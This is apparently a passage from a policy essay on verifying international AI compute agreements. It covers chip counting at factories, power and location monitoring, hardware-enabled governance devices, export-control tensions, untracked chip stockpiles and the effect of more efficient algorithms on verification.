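| Power and heat monitoring | Large undeclared data centres | Ready for large sites, but can't identify the work |
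| Signal-delay location checks | Chips too far from where they should be | Demonstrated, but needs stronger chip security |
| Software that classifies workloads | Training on chips declared for other work | 95% accurate with cooperative operators, unproven with hostile ones |
| Re-running samples of declared work | False records of what the chips did | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Meters on the chip, or flexHEGs | Training runs above an agreed size | Needs research |
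| Tests inside protected hardware | A developer submitting a different model from the one it uses | Simple versions soon, but the tests themselves are immature |

Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The chips could answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But it would be unpopular with owners, who would lose the freedom to switch their chips between answering questions and large-scale training.

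Most of these checks concern the amount of computing. Only the last one in the table directly addresses whether a developer has tested its model, which is the main duty in safety law. Governments with a good account of the world's chips would know which developers to ask about safety, but they might still not know whether the models trained on those chips were safe.

### Counting chips at the factory

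A factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month and gets 60 good dies from each makes 600,000 good dies a month. (Sixty is a high estimate for a chip as large as the H100, since only a few more fit on a wafer.) If inspectors can count the dies only to within 2%, they could fail to account for up to 12,000 a month.

The American data-centre rule applies at roughly 760 H100s for one customer. One month's uncertainty at this factory is almost 16 times that number, and nearly four times the 3,200 chips that could reach the EU's training threshold in three months. To bring the uncertainty below 760 dies a month, inspectors would need an error of less than 0.13%, and even then a year of errors in the same direction would add up to about 9,000 dies.

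A die that is unaccounted for may not have been stolen, just as missing plutonium may only be residue in the pipes. But chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects that a manufacturer can number. Most of the uncertainty arises when the manufacturer knows how many wafers it has started but not how many dies will work. After testing and packaging, a careful count could be almost exact.

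Inspectors could also compare records from different companies. An H100 needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 12,000 missing dies would be of little use without 60,000 stacks. Only three companies make nearly all of this memory, which makes such checks easier. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and judged that governments could already track every new chip from fabrication to installation. In the worst case, governments could halt production at the few factories involved.

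An inspection scheme would need to verify who the customer is as well as how many chips there are, because an accurate count would not have kept TSMC's dies out of Huawei's processors.

### Who holds the keys

Whoever controls the keys and software updates for a chip's security system has some power over the chip. Belfield's third phase could include chips that slow down or stop unless another party keeps renewing their permission to run. To a Chinese buyer, that would be the kill switch the Chinese government complained about in 2025. Dutch or Indian buyers might also dislike it.

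Petrie and colleagues reply that states can choose devices that verify but never enforce, publish the whole design, and require several governments to approve each change. These safeguards would help with openly written rules, but they would help less if a state suspects that someone tampered with the hardware during manufacture. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

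The paper proposes monitoring from outside the chips. A device on the cluster's network would compute a short digital fingerprint of all the data that passed. Optical splitters, simple parts that divide a beam of light, would let observers watch the device's components, so that neither side had to trust any particular processor. Rival states are more likely to accept something like this than a security chip designed in California. Unlike a purely remote check, it would still require inspectors at the data centre.

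### Rival chips and existing stocks

Checks on American chips could lead buyers to choose foreign chips that don't have them. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares the Chip Security Act to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts. The comparison is a fair warning, but satellite makers in the 1990s could find good parts outside the United States, while Huawei still makes only a few percent as much AI compute as Nvidia and can sell nearly all of it in China.

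The danger would grow with Huawei's output, and the waiver in the House amendment seems to have been written with that in mind. For a treaty, it would be better to include China, so that inspectors count SMIC's chips as well as TSMC's. Petrie and colleagues concede that even then, a state with its own factories could gradually leave the agreement by returning to ordinary chips. The agreement would depend on other members noticing in time.

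Existing chips are a more immediate problem. Belfield argues that stockpiling doesn't work for long, because a company with old chips can't keep up with competitors who buy new ones. This is a good argument about commercial competition, but it is weak on safety because an old H100 can still train any model it could train before. Scher and Thiergart think one type of flexHEG could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips, but someone would first have to find those chips.

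Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how many AI chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners, and the unknown owners may hold anywhere from hundreds of thousands to millions of them. Most of those owners are probably ordinary businesses, but even 300,000 chips would make more than 90 groups of 3,200. Governments would have to depend on honest declarations when an agreement began, then spend years looking for chips their partners had not declared.

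### Algorithms that need fewer chips

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10,000 H100s today would take 1,250 after three years. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. The computing needed to train the model in this example would fall below that level almost at once. A group of 3,200 H100s, which draws perhaps 5 megawatts, is already below it.

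They answer that efficiency harms some checks much more than others. Searches for hidden chips fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are far more of them. Tracking new chips still works, because inspectors follow each chip from the factory, no matter how few chips a dangerous model needs. This is a strong argument for starting the register early, since nobody has to search later for a chip that was registered when it was made.

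Efficiency also weakens the incentive to join an agreement that controls the newest chips, because a country that needs only a few thousand older ones gives up little by staying out. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if progress stopped depending on huge amounts of computing. The proposals are best suited to the most expensive models, where new dangers usually appear first, and they may give governments only a few years' warning before cheaper models can do the same things.

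### Commercial and state secrets

A training run's records can reveal how a company designs its models, and an inspector may later work for a competitor. Belfield would limit visits to the largest clusters and have inspectors check randomly chosen racks for tampering, without looking at what the chips compute. FlexHEGs, which don't exist yet, would protect the developer better by confirming only that a run had stayed within its limit. Both approaches would protect the developer reasonably well.

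An inspector who knows how many wafers entered a factory and how many good dies came out can calculate its yield, which chipmakers guard closely because it largely determines their costs. An international agency could keep the figures confidential and report only whether all wafers and chips were accounted for. TSMC might accept that if its customers' governments insisted. At SMIC, the same figures would reveal how many chips it makes for Huawei to the officials who set American export controls, so China would probably want limits on those controls in return for admitting inspectors.
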